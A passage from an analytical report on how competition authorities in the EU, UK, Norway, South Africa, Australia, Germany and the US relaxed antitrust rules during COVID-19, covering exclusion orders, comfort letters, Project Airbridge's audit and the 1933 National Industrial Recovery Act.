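The potato rules allowed cuts in output most openly. Without buyers, at least 2.65 million tonnes of potatoes from the 2019 harvest would still be in storage in July 2020, about a seventh of a normal year's production for processing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/593* (2020) permits measures including the orderly destruction of potatoes and "planning measures to reduce volumes for future plantations". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/594* (2020) lets flower growers destroy stock collectively and coordinate their planting for when restrictions ended. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/599* (2020) refers more neutrally to planning milk production in line with changing demand, but demand had fallen and the spring peak in production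 was approaching, so planning would mostly have meant producing less.

Each authorisation lasted six months. The milk authorisation applied from 1 April, a month before the Commission adopted the regulation, so it also covered agreements dairy farmers had already made. The International Competition Network records that wine producers later received an exemption.

Farmers did not need approval for individual agreements. As soon as they concluded one, they had to notify the authorities of the member state with the largest share of the production covered, and state the volume and the period. Within 25 days of the end of the six months, they had to report the volume actually covered. The agreement had to aim strictly at stabilising the sector, and it could not fix prices, divide markets or discriminate by nationality. If it broke these conditions, Article 101(1) applied again.

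For example, a group of Belgian growers could agree that each would plant 15 percent fewer potatoes for processing, but not that they would all refuse offers below €100 a tonne. A smaller crop also tends to raise the price, but growers who agreed only to plant less still had to compete for buyers.

European potato growers were allowed to make supply decisions together, whereas American hog farmers still had to decide individually how many animals to kill.

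Of the European measures taken in the pandemic, these regulations came closest to officially permitting competitors to reduce output. According to World Services Group, a network of professional firms, the Commission had used Article 222 only once before, for milk in 2016, and in a much more limited way. No other industry could have asked for the same treatment, because the article covers only agricultural products. Irish beef processors had earlier agreed to close surplus plants without any such authorisation. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court of Justice held that their agreement had the object of restricting competition, even though the industry had too much capacity.

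The reasons for the exception also limit its use as a precedent. The potatoes were going to waste anyway, and growers who could not pay to have them destroyed might have spread them on fields and contaminated the soil. The Commission was helping producers survive a collapse in demand, and buyers were still being offered more potatoes than they wanted.

### Two letters in two and a half years

The Temporary Framework had no end date. The Commission withdrew it on 3 October 2022, in a notice published the next day in the Official Journal (C 381, page 3). It explained in *Antitrust rules and coronavirus* that the exceptional circumstances that might require companies to cooperate had ended. Also on 3 October, it revised its general notice on informal guidance, which lets companies ask about novel or unresolved questions, including in a crisis. According to CDE Almería's *Commission adopts a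 more flexible antitrust Informal Guidance Notice* (2022), the criteria in the previous version, from 2004, were so strict that nobody had ever received guidance under it.

By then the framework had produced only the two comfort letters, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) presented as a meagre result. The American procedure had led to six letters in less than ten months. *The Comfort Letter is Dead*, by lawyers at McDermott Will & Emery, argues more broadly that general guidelines leave companies too much room for error, and that some will give up useful collaborations for fear of the consequences.

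In the framework, the Commission described self-assessment as a "consolidated" system, backed by extensive published guidance. On this view, most companies could compare their plans with the published conditions and go ahead. Those still in doubt could write to the mailbox, and the Commission would need to answer by formal letter only in exceptional cases. A single letter could also apply widely. The letter to Medicines for Europe was open to every manufacturer that wanted to join, while an American letter covered only the companies that had applied for it. When the European Commission (2021) announced another matchmaking event, for COVID-19 treatments, it referred to the letter of March 2021 and does not appear to have issued a new one.

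The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of how much help companies received. But the Commission has not published a count of its informal answers, so outsiders cannot check how many companies the mailbox served or how many gave up. Both letters also went to projects in which the Commission had a stake, since it had requested one and was hosting the other. No comfort letter went to competitors whose own plans had no official backing. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Return of the Comfort Letter*, called the first letter a clearance for a "highly circumscribed" type of cooperation.

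The Commission seems to have moved closer to its critics' position. Noerr's lawyers think it learned from the pandemic letters that companies need guidance in more situations than it had expected, and that this led to the more flexible 2022 notice.

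## How Britain and other countries relaxed their rules

Britain's competition regulator promised not to enforce the law, and ministers issued orders that lifted the prohibition for particular industries. Norway and South Africa also exempted whole industries, while Australia's competition authority gave immunity to groups that applied for it. The German car industry received only informal advice.

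### The British regulator's guidance

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law in the United Kingdom. It reassured companies in general terms on 19 March 2020 and followed with detailed guidance on 25 March. The CMA (2020) promised to take no action against temporary coordination that met five conditions. The coordination had to:

- be a suitable and necessary way to prevent a shortage or keep supplies secure;
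- plainly serve the public;
- leave consumers better off;
- address a critical problem caused by the pandemic;
- end as soon as that problem no longer required it.

British law exempts agreements that meet the same four conditions as Article 101(3), and companies have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. The CMA has no power to clear an agreement formally, so it explained how it would interpret the conditions during the pandemic. Cooperation that avoided a significant shortage would probably count as giving consumers their fair share of the benefit. A restriction normally has to be indispensable, but the CMA would mainly ask whether the companies could reasonably consider it necessary, given the time they had to look for alternatives. A company that had to choose a workable plan quickly would therefore probably not lose the exemption if someone later found a less restrictive one.

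The CMA even accepted a smaller range of products if this was necessary to avoid a shortage. For example, two flour millers could agree to stop milling speciality flours so that their machines produced only plain flour. But the CMA would still have pursued them if they had agreed to keep prices up after losing their restaurant customers. It also warned large retailers not to exclude smaller rivals from joint efforts.

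The guidance could not prevent private lawsuits, although the CMA noted that British courts might take it into account. It also did not bind the European Commission, and EU competition law still applied in the UK until the end of 2020. Companies still unsure about a critically important matter could ask the CMA for informal guidance, but the CMA warned that it had few staff to spare.

The CMA set no end date for its guidance. *UK competition law after the pandemic* (2020), by the law firm CMS, reported that the guidance was still in place in mid-December 2020 and urged companies to plan how they would unwind their cooperation. The CMA later withdrew the guidance because circumstances had changed.

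### How ministers lifted the prohibition

The "Chapter I prohibition" in the Competition Act 1998 bans anticompetitive agreements and is the British counterpart of Article 101(1). Schedule 3 of the Act lets a minister exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The minister can exclude a single agreement or a whole category, and can backdate the exclusion.

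Governments had rarely used this power. In *A summary of the government's response to date, 14 May 2020* (2020), the law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted four orders in the previous 20 years, concerning warships, weapons, nuclear submarines and petroleum supply. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020) records that ministers then made five in less than five weeks. They added two more later in the pandemic.

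| Exclusion order | In force from | End |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 28 March 2020 | Revoked 8 October 2020 |
| Health services in England | 28 March 2020 | Revoked 29 July 2021 |
| Solent ferries | 28 March 2020 | Revoked 29 July 2021 |
| Health services in Wales | 21 April 2020 | Revoked 29 July 2021 |
| Dairy produce | 2 May 2020 | Expired 1 August 2020 |
| Groceries, second order | 11 January 2021 | Expired 31 March 2021 |
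| Health services in England, second order | 2022 | Expired 31 March 2022 |

After several supermarkets asked whether they could cooperate, the government announced a relaxation on 19 March 2020, according to Bristows' *COVID-19* (2020). The grocery order took effect nine days later. By convention, an order of this kind takes effect at least 21 days after ministers lay it before Parliament, but ministers brought the grocery, ferry and dairy orders into force the day after laying them. They also skipped formal consultation on the ferry and dairy orders.

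An exclusion order gave companies much firmer protection than the CMA's guidance. Neither the CMA nor a customer could win a case under the Chapter I prohibition where it did not apply. But the orders left the separate ban on abuse of market power in place, and ministers could not suspend EU law. For example, a British supermarket and a French supplier could both use the grocery order, but until the end of 2020 they still had to consider Article 101 if their agreement affected trade between the UK and an EU country.

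### What the grocery order allowed

*The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) let retailers and their suppliers coordinate on eight matters:

- limits on how much of a product each customer could buy;
- sharing staff or premises, and bringing in workers from other industries;
- the range of groceries on sale, including simpler product specifications;
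- daily stock levels and shortages;
- the services that transport and storage companies were providing;
- help for critical workers and for vulnerable or isolated people, such as priority deliveries;
- temporary store closures and opening hours;
- supplies to areas that were particularly vulnerable to shortages.

Transport and storage companies had their own list of five permitted activities. They could share information about available workers, warehouse space, storage services and delivery vehicles, and they could share staff and premises.

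Neither group could share "any information regarding costs or pricing". An agreement also had to be intended to prevent or reduce disruption to grocery supplies for a reason connected to coronavirus. "Groceries" included alcohol, pet food, toiletries and non-prescription medicines, but not petrol, clothing, flowers, toys or tobacco.

Suppose two supermarkets in the same town agreed to limit each customer to two bags of flour, close one store on Sundays and move its drivers to the other. The order covered all of this, but not a conversation about the price of the flour. It also didn't cover discussions of costs, including the drivers' wages, so even a sensible discussion of who would pay for the overtime could have taken the supermarkets outside the order.

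Companies could make agreements without anyone's approval, but they had to notify the minister within 14 days, giving the names of the parties, a description of the agreement, its date and the groceries concerned. If they had already acted on the agreement when the order took effect, the 14 days ran from the day the order took effect. The minister had to publish every agreement in a register. Notification was a condition of the exclusion, so a company that missed the deadline risked losing its protection.

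The order also applied to agreements made since 1 March 2020. Without this, the supermarkets would have had no protection for plans they had discussed while ministers were still drafting the order.

### Hospitals, ferries and milk

The health orders covered contracts under which private hospitals lent capacity to the National Health Service (NHS) in England and Wales. The orders let private hospitals and NHS bodies share information on capacity, staff and facilities, buy supplies together and coordinate their activities in particular areas, according to CMS. They could not share prices or costs.

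*The Competition Act 1998 (Solent Maritime Crossings) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2020) covered only the three ferry businesses between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland (Hovertravel, Red Funnel and Wightlink). The island depended on them for medical supplies and for patients' journeys to mainland hospitals, but with passenger demand falling and staff likely to be ill, all three might have cut the same sailings. The order let them agree on timetables and routes and share staff and facilities. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Solent Maritime Crossings) (Coronavirus)* (2020) gives the example of a joint timetable that would keep at least a minimal service running.

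*The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* went furthest in relaxing competition rules. Cafés and restaurants had closed just as cows were entering the "spring flush", when milk production normally rises 12 percent above the yearly average. Raw milk spoils quickly, and British dairies had limited equipment for turning it into butter or powder. The order therefore allowed farmers and dairies to coordinate "the temporary reduction of milk production", as long as they did not aim to push a competitor out of the market. They could also share information about surplus milk, stocks and spare processing capacity.

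The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus)* (2020) assesses the risks of this permission. Officials expected agreed cuts to make little difference, because farmers can reduce a cow's output only slightly by changing its diet. They also thought consumers would lose little, since farmers would otherwise have poured the surplus away rather than sold it cheaply. Their main concern was that companies would learn how their competitors operated. They weighed this against the risk that farms would fail and leave the country short of milk once restaurants reopened.

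### What the companies notified

The numbers in the government's register run to at least 18 for groceries, four for health services in England, three for the ferries and two for dairy produce. They do not show how many separate projects there were, because some belong to new versions of earlier agreements and several companies could each notify the same agreement.

Seven supermarket chains agreed to find which of their customers the government had identified as vulnerable, according to Iceland's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020). Each compared the government's data with its own list of delivery or loyalty-card customers, then emailed the people it found to offer them priority delivery slots. The chains had been discussing help for vulnerable customers with the environment department, Defra, since 9 March, and had spoken to the prime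 minister on 21 March, a week before the order took effect. Four of them later made a similar arrangement in Northern Ireland, according to Tesco's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020).

The trade association Dairy UK (2020) surveyed processors to find spare capacity for the surplus milk. One employee handled the replies, and members saw only anonymous totals. Companies that expected to throw milk away also learned which others had spare capacity, but not how much each had.

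Dairy UK would not start without legal clearance, and the order was not ready. On 21 April, a Defra official wrote in an email that the exclusion would be retrospective, so the association should "consider the changes to be effective now". The survey went out that week, and the order took effect on 2 May, backdated to 1 April. If ministers had dropped or narrowed the order before then, the email would have been a weak defence against a private suit.

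Some notices also seem to have come late. The deadline for the April milk survey was 16 May, but Dairy UK's notice is dated 22 May. Iceland's is dated 20 May, although the supermarkets began matching customers on 3 April. Tesco refers to an earlier notice of 10 April, which may have covered Iceland too. The government still published the later notices, so an entry in the register does not prove that a court would have found the agreement protected.

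Parts of the ferry companies' agreement may have fallen outside the exclusion. In the Isle of Wight Transport Infrastructure Board's *Cross Solent Transport Disruption* (2021), the three operators agreed to accept each other's tickets when a service failed "for any reason", including bad weather and strikes, but the order covered only disruption connected to coronavirus. They also planned to agree the commercial terms for accepting the tickets, which would have been difficult without discussing prices. A challenge was unlikely, though, because the board had organised the agreement and met the operators monthly.

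### How the orders ended

The four orders made in March and April 2020 for groceries, health services and ferries had no fixed end date. Each would end when the minister published a notice that the disruption was over, with at least 28 days' warning. A parliamentary committee that checks such legislation doubted whether the Act allowed ministers to give themselves the power to set the end date later without new legislation. It questioned the Welsh health order on this point in May and the dairy order in June.

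In September 2020 ministers amended the orders still in force so that each would last until they revoked it by a further order. Companies still received 28 days' notice. No company seems to have lost its protection as a result, but a flaw of this kind gives a plaintiff an argument that an order is invalid. A drafter can avoid it by setting an expiry date at the start, as in the dairy order, which was set to expire three months after it took effect.

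Ministers revoked the grocery order in October 2020, when the government's contracts for delivering food to people shielding at home ended. The health and ferry orders lasted until July 2021, almost four months after the contracts behind the health orders had ended. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2021) describes the second grocery order as a contingency measure, in case the pandemic and the end of the Brexit transition disrupted food supplies together. The government's page *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists the second order on health services in England, which expired in March 2022.

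### Carbon dioxide and fuel in 2021

Ministers used the power again for shortages that had little to do with the virus. In September 2021 high gas prices led the fertiliser maker CF to halt production at its British plants, which also supplied much of the carbon dioxide that food companies and slaughterhouses used. *The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* (2021) excluded agreements between CF and its distributors, and among the distributors, that were meant to prevent or reduce disruption to the carbon dioxide supply. It kept the duty to notify agreements.

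This time ministers moved more slowly. They made the order on 20 October, but it did not take effect until 15 November, according to the catalogue of the official publisher, TSO (2021). It expired on 31 January 2022.

Ministers did not need a new order for fuel, because *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* had already excluded from competition law an agreement between the government and the petroleum industry on emergency supplies. When panic buying emptied petrol stations in September 2021, ministers could therefore activate the agreement within days, allowing fuel companies to share information and direct deliveries to the places that were running out.

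### Norway and South Africa exempt whole industries

On 18 March 2020 the Norwegian government exempted passenger and goods transport from the national ban on anticompetitive agreements, initially for three months. Air travel had collapsed, and much of Norway depends on domestic flights. The country's airlines, including SAS, Norwegian and Widerøe, could now agree on schedules and routes as far as necessary to keep essential connections open.

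Norway faced the same limit as Britain. Its government could suspend national law but not the competition rules of the European Economic Area, which apply when an agreement affects trade between member countries. The European Competition Network's promise not to intervene reduced the risk for airlines but did not bind courts.

South Africa's trade minister used block exemptions, regulations that exempt a category of agreements instead of particular companies. He issued the first, for health care, on 19 March 2020, four days after the government declared a national disaster. It let hospitals, laboratories, medical suppliers and others coordinate, at the health department's request, on matters such as supplying equipment and allocating patients. They could not agree on prices unless the health minister authorised it. Exemptions for banks, shopping-centre landlords and hotels followed within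 days.

South Africa's exemptions for banks and landlords were unusual because they allowed competitors to agree on some of the terms they offered customers. Banks could coordinate payment holidays and other debt relief, and landlords could agree on rent discounts for shops. The British orders did not allow companies to share even the information needed for such agreements. The South African agreements were likely to help the customers who owed the money, which made the risk easier to accept. The exemptions were to last until the minister withdrew them or the national disaster ended, and the disaster ended in April 2022.

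### Australia's interim authorisations

Australian companies could apply to their regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), for immunity. An ordinary authorisation takes months, but the ACCC can grant an interim one while it considers the application. In 2020 it granted interim authorisations to more than 20 groups, including banks, private hospitals, makers of medical equipment and energy companies.

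The ACCC answered the large supermarkets in about three days, in late March 2020. It allowed them to coordinate with each other and with suppliers to keep goods on the shelves and distribute them fairly, but not to agree on retail prices. It also allowed the regional airline Rex to coordinate schedules and share revenue with Qantas and Virgin Australia on ten routes.

The immunity extends to private suits, but only for conduct the authorisation covers. The ACCC can attach conditions, such as a duty to report the group's decisions, and can revoke an interim authorisation at any time. It publishes the applications, other parties' comments and its own decisions in a register, so a competitor that feels excluded can object before the final decision. Under the British orders, a competitor learned of an agreement only after the companies had made it.

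An Australian company still had no protection until the decision, so it could not act first and notify later, as a British supermarket could. But after the decision, it had an official document that named the conduct and confirmed the immunity.

### German advice on restarting car production

A single missing part can stop a car assembly line, so after the first lockdown German carmakers had to restart their factories together with hundreds of suppliers, some of them close to insolvency. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) drew up rules for coordinating the restart and helping suppliers in financial trouble. It discussed them with the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, which announced in June 2020 that it saw no reason to intervene.

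The authority's advice applied to a particular plan and did not change the law. The authority could have reconsidered if companies had used the discussions to align prices or put joint pressure on suppliers, and a supplier could still have gone to court. Since January 2021, German companies with a substantial legal and economic interest have had a right to ask the authority for a decision that it sees no grounds to act. The authority should decide within six months, which is too slow for most emergencies.

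### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Trigger | Speed | Legal protection | Transparency | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance | Risk of shortages | Published 25 March 2020 | CMA does not act; private suits possible | Public text; no list of users | None set; later withdrawn |
| UK exclusion orders | Disruption to a particular industry | Nine days from announcement for groceries | National ban does not apply, even to some earlier agreements | Public register of agreements | Fixed date or revocation |
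| Norwegian regulation | Collapse in travel | In place by 18 March 2020 | National ban does not apply | Public regulation | Three months at first |
| South African block exemptions | National disaster | Four days from declaration for health care | National ban does not apply | Public regulations | End of disaster or withdrawal |
| Australian interim authorisation | Application by companies | About three days for supermarkets | Immunity from public and private suits | Public register of applications and decisions | Final decision or revocation |
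| German informal advice | Restart of car plants | No set deadline | Authority does not act; private suits possible | Announcement of the outcome | Tied to the crisis |

An exclusion order or block exemption suits an emergency in which many companies need to do similar things, because the government can describe the conduct once for all of them. If only a few companies are involved and their plan is unusual, a decision on their application is safer, because officials can examine the details and set conditions. Either way, a government needs the legal power before the emergency begins. The CMA and the Bundeskartellamt lacked the power to give immunity, even if they wanted to help.

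### Where competitors could agree to cut capacity

The British dairy order was the clearest case of letting competitors reduce supply, because it named lower production as something they could agree on. The ferry order, the Norwegian regulation and the Australian authorisation for the three airlines allowed companies to coordinate schedules and routes, which could mean fewer services. Supermarkets in Britain could agree to close stores, shorten opening hours and sell a smaller range. All of these measures changed the law or gave immunity under it.

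Companies that relied on the CMA's guidance had much less freedom. They could reduce their range of products to avoid a shortage, but could not cut output to keep prices up. The German advice covered restarting production, and the South African exemptions for banks and landlords covered payment terms.

The dairy and transport measures also responded to a fall in demand. Farmers had more milk than they could sell, and ferries and aircraft were running half empty. Nobody asked these companies to hold back a product that customers still wanted. The grocery order did apply while demand was surging, but its purchase limits were meant to spread scarce goods such as flour among more customers.

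Some companies that were allowed to coordinate timetables agreed on a minimum service rather than a maximum. The schedule that the Solent ferry operators notified in February 2021, for example, committed Wightlink to seven daily crossings each way between Yarmouth and Lymington but left it free to run more.

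## Whether emergency cooperation worked and what it cost

In 2020 competition authorities approved cooperation because they expected it to get scarce goods to the public sooner. Federal auditors later examined Project Airbridge, the American programme of supply flights, making it one of the few projects where that expectation can be checked independently. Evidence about other projects comes mostly from the authorities that approved them or the companies that took part.

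### What Project Airbridge delivered

FEMA paid to fly in protective equipment that American distributors had bought from overseas factories. The first flight landed in New York on 29 March 2020 and the last in Ohio on 30 June, according to the news site HSToday's summary of an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general. FEMA spent $237.6 million to move about 1.1 billion items, or roughly 22 cents an item.

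By 18 June FEMA had completed 227 flights and expected about 249 in all, which puts the average cost at just under $1 million a flight. The flights carried 937 million gloves, about 85 percent of the 1.1 billion items. They also carried 113.4 million surgical masks and 50.9 million gowns, but fewer than 1.5 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes. The total is therefore a poor measure of how far the programme relieved the shortage of respirators.

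The flights cut the journey from about 36 days to four but did not add to the world's supply of gloves. Faster delivery helps a hospital only if its distributor would otherwise have run out while waiting for the slower shipment. The inspector general found that the participating distributors already had large and growing stocks, and that FEMA had not properly assessed whether they needed the flights.

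Air freight made the deliveries faster, but the Department of Homeland Security OIG's *FEMA Did Not Provide Sufficient Oversight of Project Airbridge* (2023) concluded that they appeared to have done little to reduce critical shortages. This finding weakens the Justice Department's argument that air freight made the distributors' cooperation especially beneficial. The report came out in February 2023, almost two years after the antitrust letter had expired.

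FEMA disagreed with some of the conclusions and pointed to disrupted supply chains, rising demand and hospital staff without equipment. The auditors replied that they did not dispute the shortages but doubted whether the flights were an effective and efficient remedy. The Department of Homeland Security OIG's entry for the audit lists no questioned costs, so the criticism was about value and oversight, not improper spending.

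Some state officials were more positive. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, told Cargo Facts, a trade publication, that he was "very supportive" of the programme, although it did not meet his state's full needs. However, governors could not tell how much of what arrived the distributors would have delivered without the flights.

### Who received the supplies and who gained

In return for free transport, the distributors agreed to deliver at least half of the goods, at a reasonable price, to customers in areas the government had prioritised. They could sell the rest wherever they liked and keep any profit. A source familiar with the programme told CNN (2020) that distributors received a list of the worst-affected counties every few days.

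The auditors could trace only 35 percent of the goods to designated health care facilities in the priority areas, though the true share may have been higher. The difference between 35 and 50 percent of the 1.1 billion items is about 165 million. The auditors blamed FEMA for defining the requirements so poorly that it could not hold the distributors to them.

Reporters had questioned the terms much earlier. The Los Angeles Times published *Trump plan for coronavirus supplies yields payoff for favored companies* (2020) less than three weeks after the first flight. The Washington Post later found that the flights had saved the distributors at least $91 million in shipping, and Mother Jones reported that the government did not require them to pass the savings on to hospitals or states. A "reasonable price" could therefore include freight that taxpayers had paid for.

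Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, said the government was "using taxpayer dollars to distribute private resources". A FEMA spokeswoman replied that the agency paid to shorten the journey and that distributing the goods was the companies' job. Both comments appear in *White House's pandemic relief effort Project Airbridge is swathed in secrecy*, The Nation Thailand's copy of the Post's investigation.

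A distributor can keep a subsidy without consulting a rival, so these findings are not evidence of collusion. The Justice Department's letter forbade the distributors to use their cooperation to raise prices, but it did not require them to share any savings with hospitals. If officials wanted hospitals to pay less, they needed to require that in the flight agreement.

### The search for later collusion

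In 2020 the International Competition Network began a two-part project. The first part covered how authorities assessed cooperation before it began, and the second was to cover "crisis cartels", which firms form in response to an economic shock. The network presented an interim report on the first part in May 2022 and planned to study the cartels in 2022 and 2023. In July 2024 its *ICN in brief 2024 2025* (2024) still listed the format and leader of the crisis-cartel project as "TBA".

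Economic theory does not clearly predict whether a crisis will lead to more cartels. *Crisis cartels* (2021), by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that falling demand makes a cartel harder to maintain, because members cannot tell whether a rival's lower price means cheating or weak sales. But a firm that expects to go bankrupt may see collusion as its best option, and French beef producers formed a cartel after demand for beef fell. Oxera expected the pandemic to produce perhaps a few new cartels, and thought government subsidies and strict time limits on cooperation would keep the number down.

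A small number of prosecutions would not be strong evidence that few cartels formed. *Fixing Markets, Not Prices*, a study of cartels in Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that detection came to "a virtual halt" when the pandemic began. Authorities that had moved staff to urgent requests, or could not search offices during a lockdown, were likely to miss some cartels.

In June 2020 Kenya's competition authority learned that an association of travel agents was recommending that its members stop giving customers credit, so that their businesses would survive. The authority ordered the association to stop and to let each agent negotiate its own terms. According to the International Competition Network, the association then revised its policy. The case shows how easily a trade association can respond to a crisis by recommending the same terms of sale to all its members, but it isn't evidence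 that clearance led to collusion, because the agents had acted without official permission.

In South Africa, where landlords had permission to coordinate rent relief, one respondent told the competition authority that the exemption might have given landlords a platform for anticompetitive coordination. Arteiro mentions this suspicion among the perceived side effects in *Competition Commission's Report on the effects of the Covid-19 Block Exemption*, but it was not a finding by the authority.

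It is also difficult to check whether companies ended their cooperation as promised. The American medical distributors had to notify the Justice Department when they ended theirs, but their promises did not require anyone to publish that notice, so a hospital would have had to ask whether the group still existed.

Brazil left a clearer record. Six food and drink companies, including Nestlé, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, told the competition authority that they wanted to help small shops reopen. Their project ran from May to October 2020, and they gave notice before extending it by 30 days. They reported spending about 370 million reais and giving masks and hand gel to around 300,000 small businesses. These are the companies' own figures, but a reviewer can see from the record when the project was due to end and what it was supposed to have delivered.

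### What the authorities' own reviews found

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, published one of the most detailed reviews, *COVID-19-related authorisations* (2021). The ACCC received 33 applications and approved 28, and the applicants withdrew the other five. Most of the first 29 interim decisions took two business days or less, and the slowest took 11 business days, compared with the ACCC's usual target of 28 calendar days for urgent requests. To work this fast, the ACCC postponed other work, and its staff worked nights and weekends.

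Shopping-centre owners received permission within a day to coordinate rent relief for small tenants, but withdrew their application six weeks later because the government had introduced a mandatory leasing code that made the agreement unnecessary. In 2021 private health insurers asked to extend and widen their cooperation. The ACCC granted the extension but refused the wider scope, because the insurers had not shown that the wider cooperation was worth the loss of competition. The insurers then withdrew their application.

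Other plans never became applications because businesses changed or dropped them after the ACCC raised concerns in early discussions. The ACCC described some enquiries as "opportunistic" attempts to get cover for conduct that would harm consumers, and others as "nice to have". American figures leave out such cases too. Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* (2020) raises the possibility that companies withdraw requests before the Justice Department can publish a refusal.

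Australian officials also monitored cooperation after approving it. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *ACCC authorisations keep industries afloat during COVID-19*, reports that more than 80 percent of the interim authorisations required companies to notify the ACCC of certain developments or report to it, sometimes every fortnight. ACCC staff attended the supermarkets' meetings and were satisfied that the cooperation served the public. They were well placed to judge, but they were assessing an arrangement their own agency had approved. The review contains no estimate of the arrangement's effect on prices or stocks.

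Competition Commission South Africa's *Publication of the Impact Assessment on COVID Response* (2021) calls the country's health care exemption largely a success because companies used it extensively, though extensive use does not prove that patients were better off.

Landlords agreed on rent relief with each tenant separately because tenants' needs varied, and the common relief package that the exemption allowed never came about. The authority still credited the exemption with giving the industry a place to discuss relief, and found that the relief was substantial and saved many jobs. But a landlord can usually discount a tenant's rent without an agreement with other landlords, so much of this relief might have come without the exemption.

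### Whether legal fear had been holding companies back

In July 2020 the trade journal Global Competition Review surveyed law firms and company lawyers. Oxera reports that 63 percent had seen no change in collaboration between competitors during the pandemic, while 37 percent had seen more. Pooling of resources had increased most often. Few respondents had seen more agreements to divide markets, but Oxera notes that lawyers have good reason not to report market sharing by their clients. The survey does not show whether the extra collaboration happened because of the clearances or because companies needed it.

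Many of the American applicants seem not to have waited for permission. The medical distributors had already started work, as the law firm White & Case noted in *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations*, and so had three later applicants. Federal officials had asked some of them to cooperate, so they may have expected approval, but their legal worries did not stop them. New Zealand temporarily changed its law to allow interim authorisations, but the ACCC understands that nobody applied for one.

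Dairy UK, however, held back its milk survey until officials assured it of legal cover. Australian companies filed about as many applications for authorisation as the ACCC receives in a normal year, most of them within six weeks. But they had a stronger reason to apply, because Australian law bans many agreements between competitors, even ones that might benefit the public, unless the ACCC authorises them.

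Legal risk therefore probably delayed some projects, but there is little evidence that antitrust law was a major cause of the shortages. The University of Amsterdam economists Schinkel and d'Ailly argued that relaxing the rules promised little extra supply and undermined the authorities' standing. In a 2020 discussion, the OECD similarly warned governments not to use crises as an excuse to weaken competition policy. Schinkel and d'Ailly may go too far, however, because Dairy UK had hesitated over a survey that might save milk, and clearance allowed it.

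### The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933

The United States had tried a much broader relaxation during the Great Depression. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry draw up a "code of fair competition" and suspended antitrust law for companies that followed it. In return, the companies had to raise wages and bargain with independent unions. *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004) reports that by 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80 percent of private employment outside farming.

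Most codes limited competition, most often by setting a minimum price. Some restricted production or investment in new plants. Under some codes, a company that wanted to cut its price had to announce the cut and wait, which gave its competitors time to dissuade it. The Supreme Court struck the Act down in May 1935.

Cole and Ohanian wanted to explain why the recovery was so weak. Output per adult was 39 percent below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27 percent below it in 1939, although productivity had recovered and bank panics had ended. They compared industries and found that wages and prices rose in those covered by the policies but not in the others. They then built a mathematical model of the economy in which companies and workers in some industries bargain over the gains from collusion. In the model, higher prices reduce sales and higher wages reduce hiring, so people outside the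 protected industries struggle to get in. They compared this model with a competitive version and with what happened between 1934 and 1939.

They concluded that the policies accounted for about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and the trend. When output is 27 percent below trend, that share is about 16 percentage points.

The estimate depends on the model, and it combines the effect of suspending antitrust law with the effects of the higher wages that companies had to pay and the stronger union rights that Congress passed in 1935. Other economists put more weight on wages. *Behavior of the Labor Market* (2012) cites work by Powell, who argued that the Act's high wages led companies to replace workers with machines.

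The Levy Institute's *The New New Deal Fracas* (2009), a reply to Cole and Ohanian, disputes their account more on public spending than on cartels. It defends the New Deal's public works and relief programmes, and attributes the persistent unemployment to the government's failure to hire everyone who was willing and able to work. But the institute agreed with the two economists that vigorous antitrust enforcement benefits consumers and the economy.

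The 60 percent figure cannot be applied to 2020 because the 1933 Act was designed to raise prices and wages across most of the economy, while the pandemic clearances covered particular shortages and almost always excluded prices. The estimate is also hard to test because, as Taylor notes in *Cartels or Fair Competition?*, history offers few examples of cartels on such a scale.

The steel industry's continued collusion after the Act ended is more relevant. Between June 1935 and May 1936, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions, at prices 50 percent above foreign ones. A pricing method the industry had adopted under the Act helped the companies keep colluding. Each mill calculated its delivered price as if the steel came from the same agreed place, so their quotes matched.

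The government also made it easy for the steel companies to keep colluding. Ickes ordered steel from Germany, but Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from the industry and its union, and the attorney general announced that he would not prosecute. The Justice Department brought only 57 new antitrust cases between 1935 and 1939, compared with 223 in the next five years. The collusion survived both because the companies had learned how to coordinate and because enforcers let them continue, so an expiry date alone would not have stopped it.

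### Checks after a clearance expires

A reviewer needs access to company records and the power to compare them with what the companies promised. The inspector general recommended that FEMA write future partnership agreements so that it can monitor and enforce them. FEMA accepted this and aimed to have the new procedures ready by the end of 2024. With that access, a reviewer of any emergency clearance should do the following:

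1. Compare the forecast shortage with the participants' stocks, incoming shipments and unfilled orders on the day the cooperation began. If they already had plenty, the clearance may have brought the public little benefit.
2. Follow the goods to the final user. The reviewer should report goods that went to the wrong place separately from goods that nobody can trace.
3. Compare prices and profit margins before, during and after the cooperation, and deduct any subsidy from the companies' costs. Similar products outside the clearance can show how much prices would have risen anyway.
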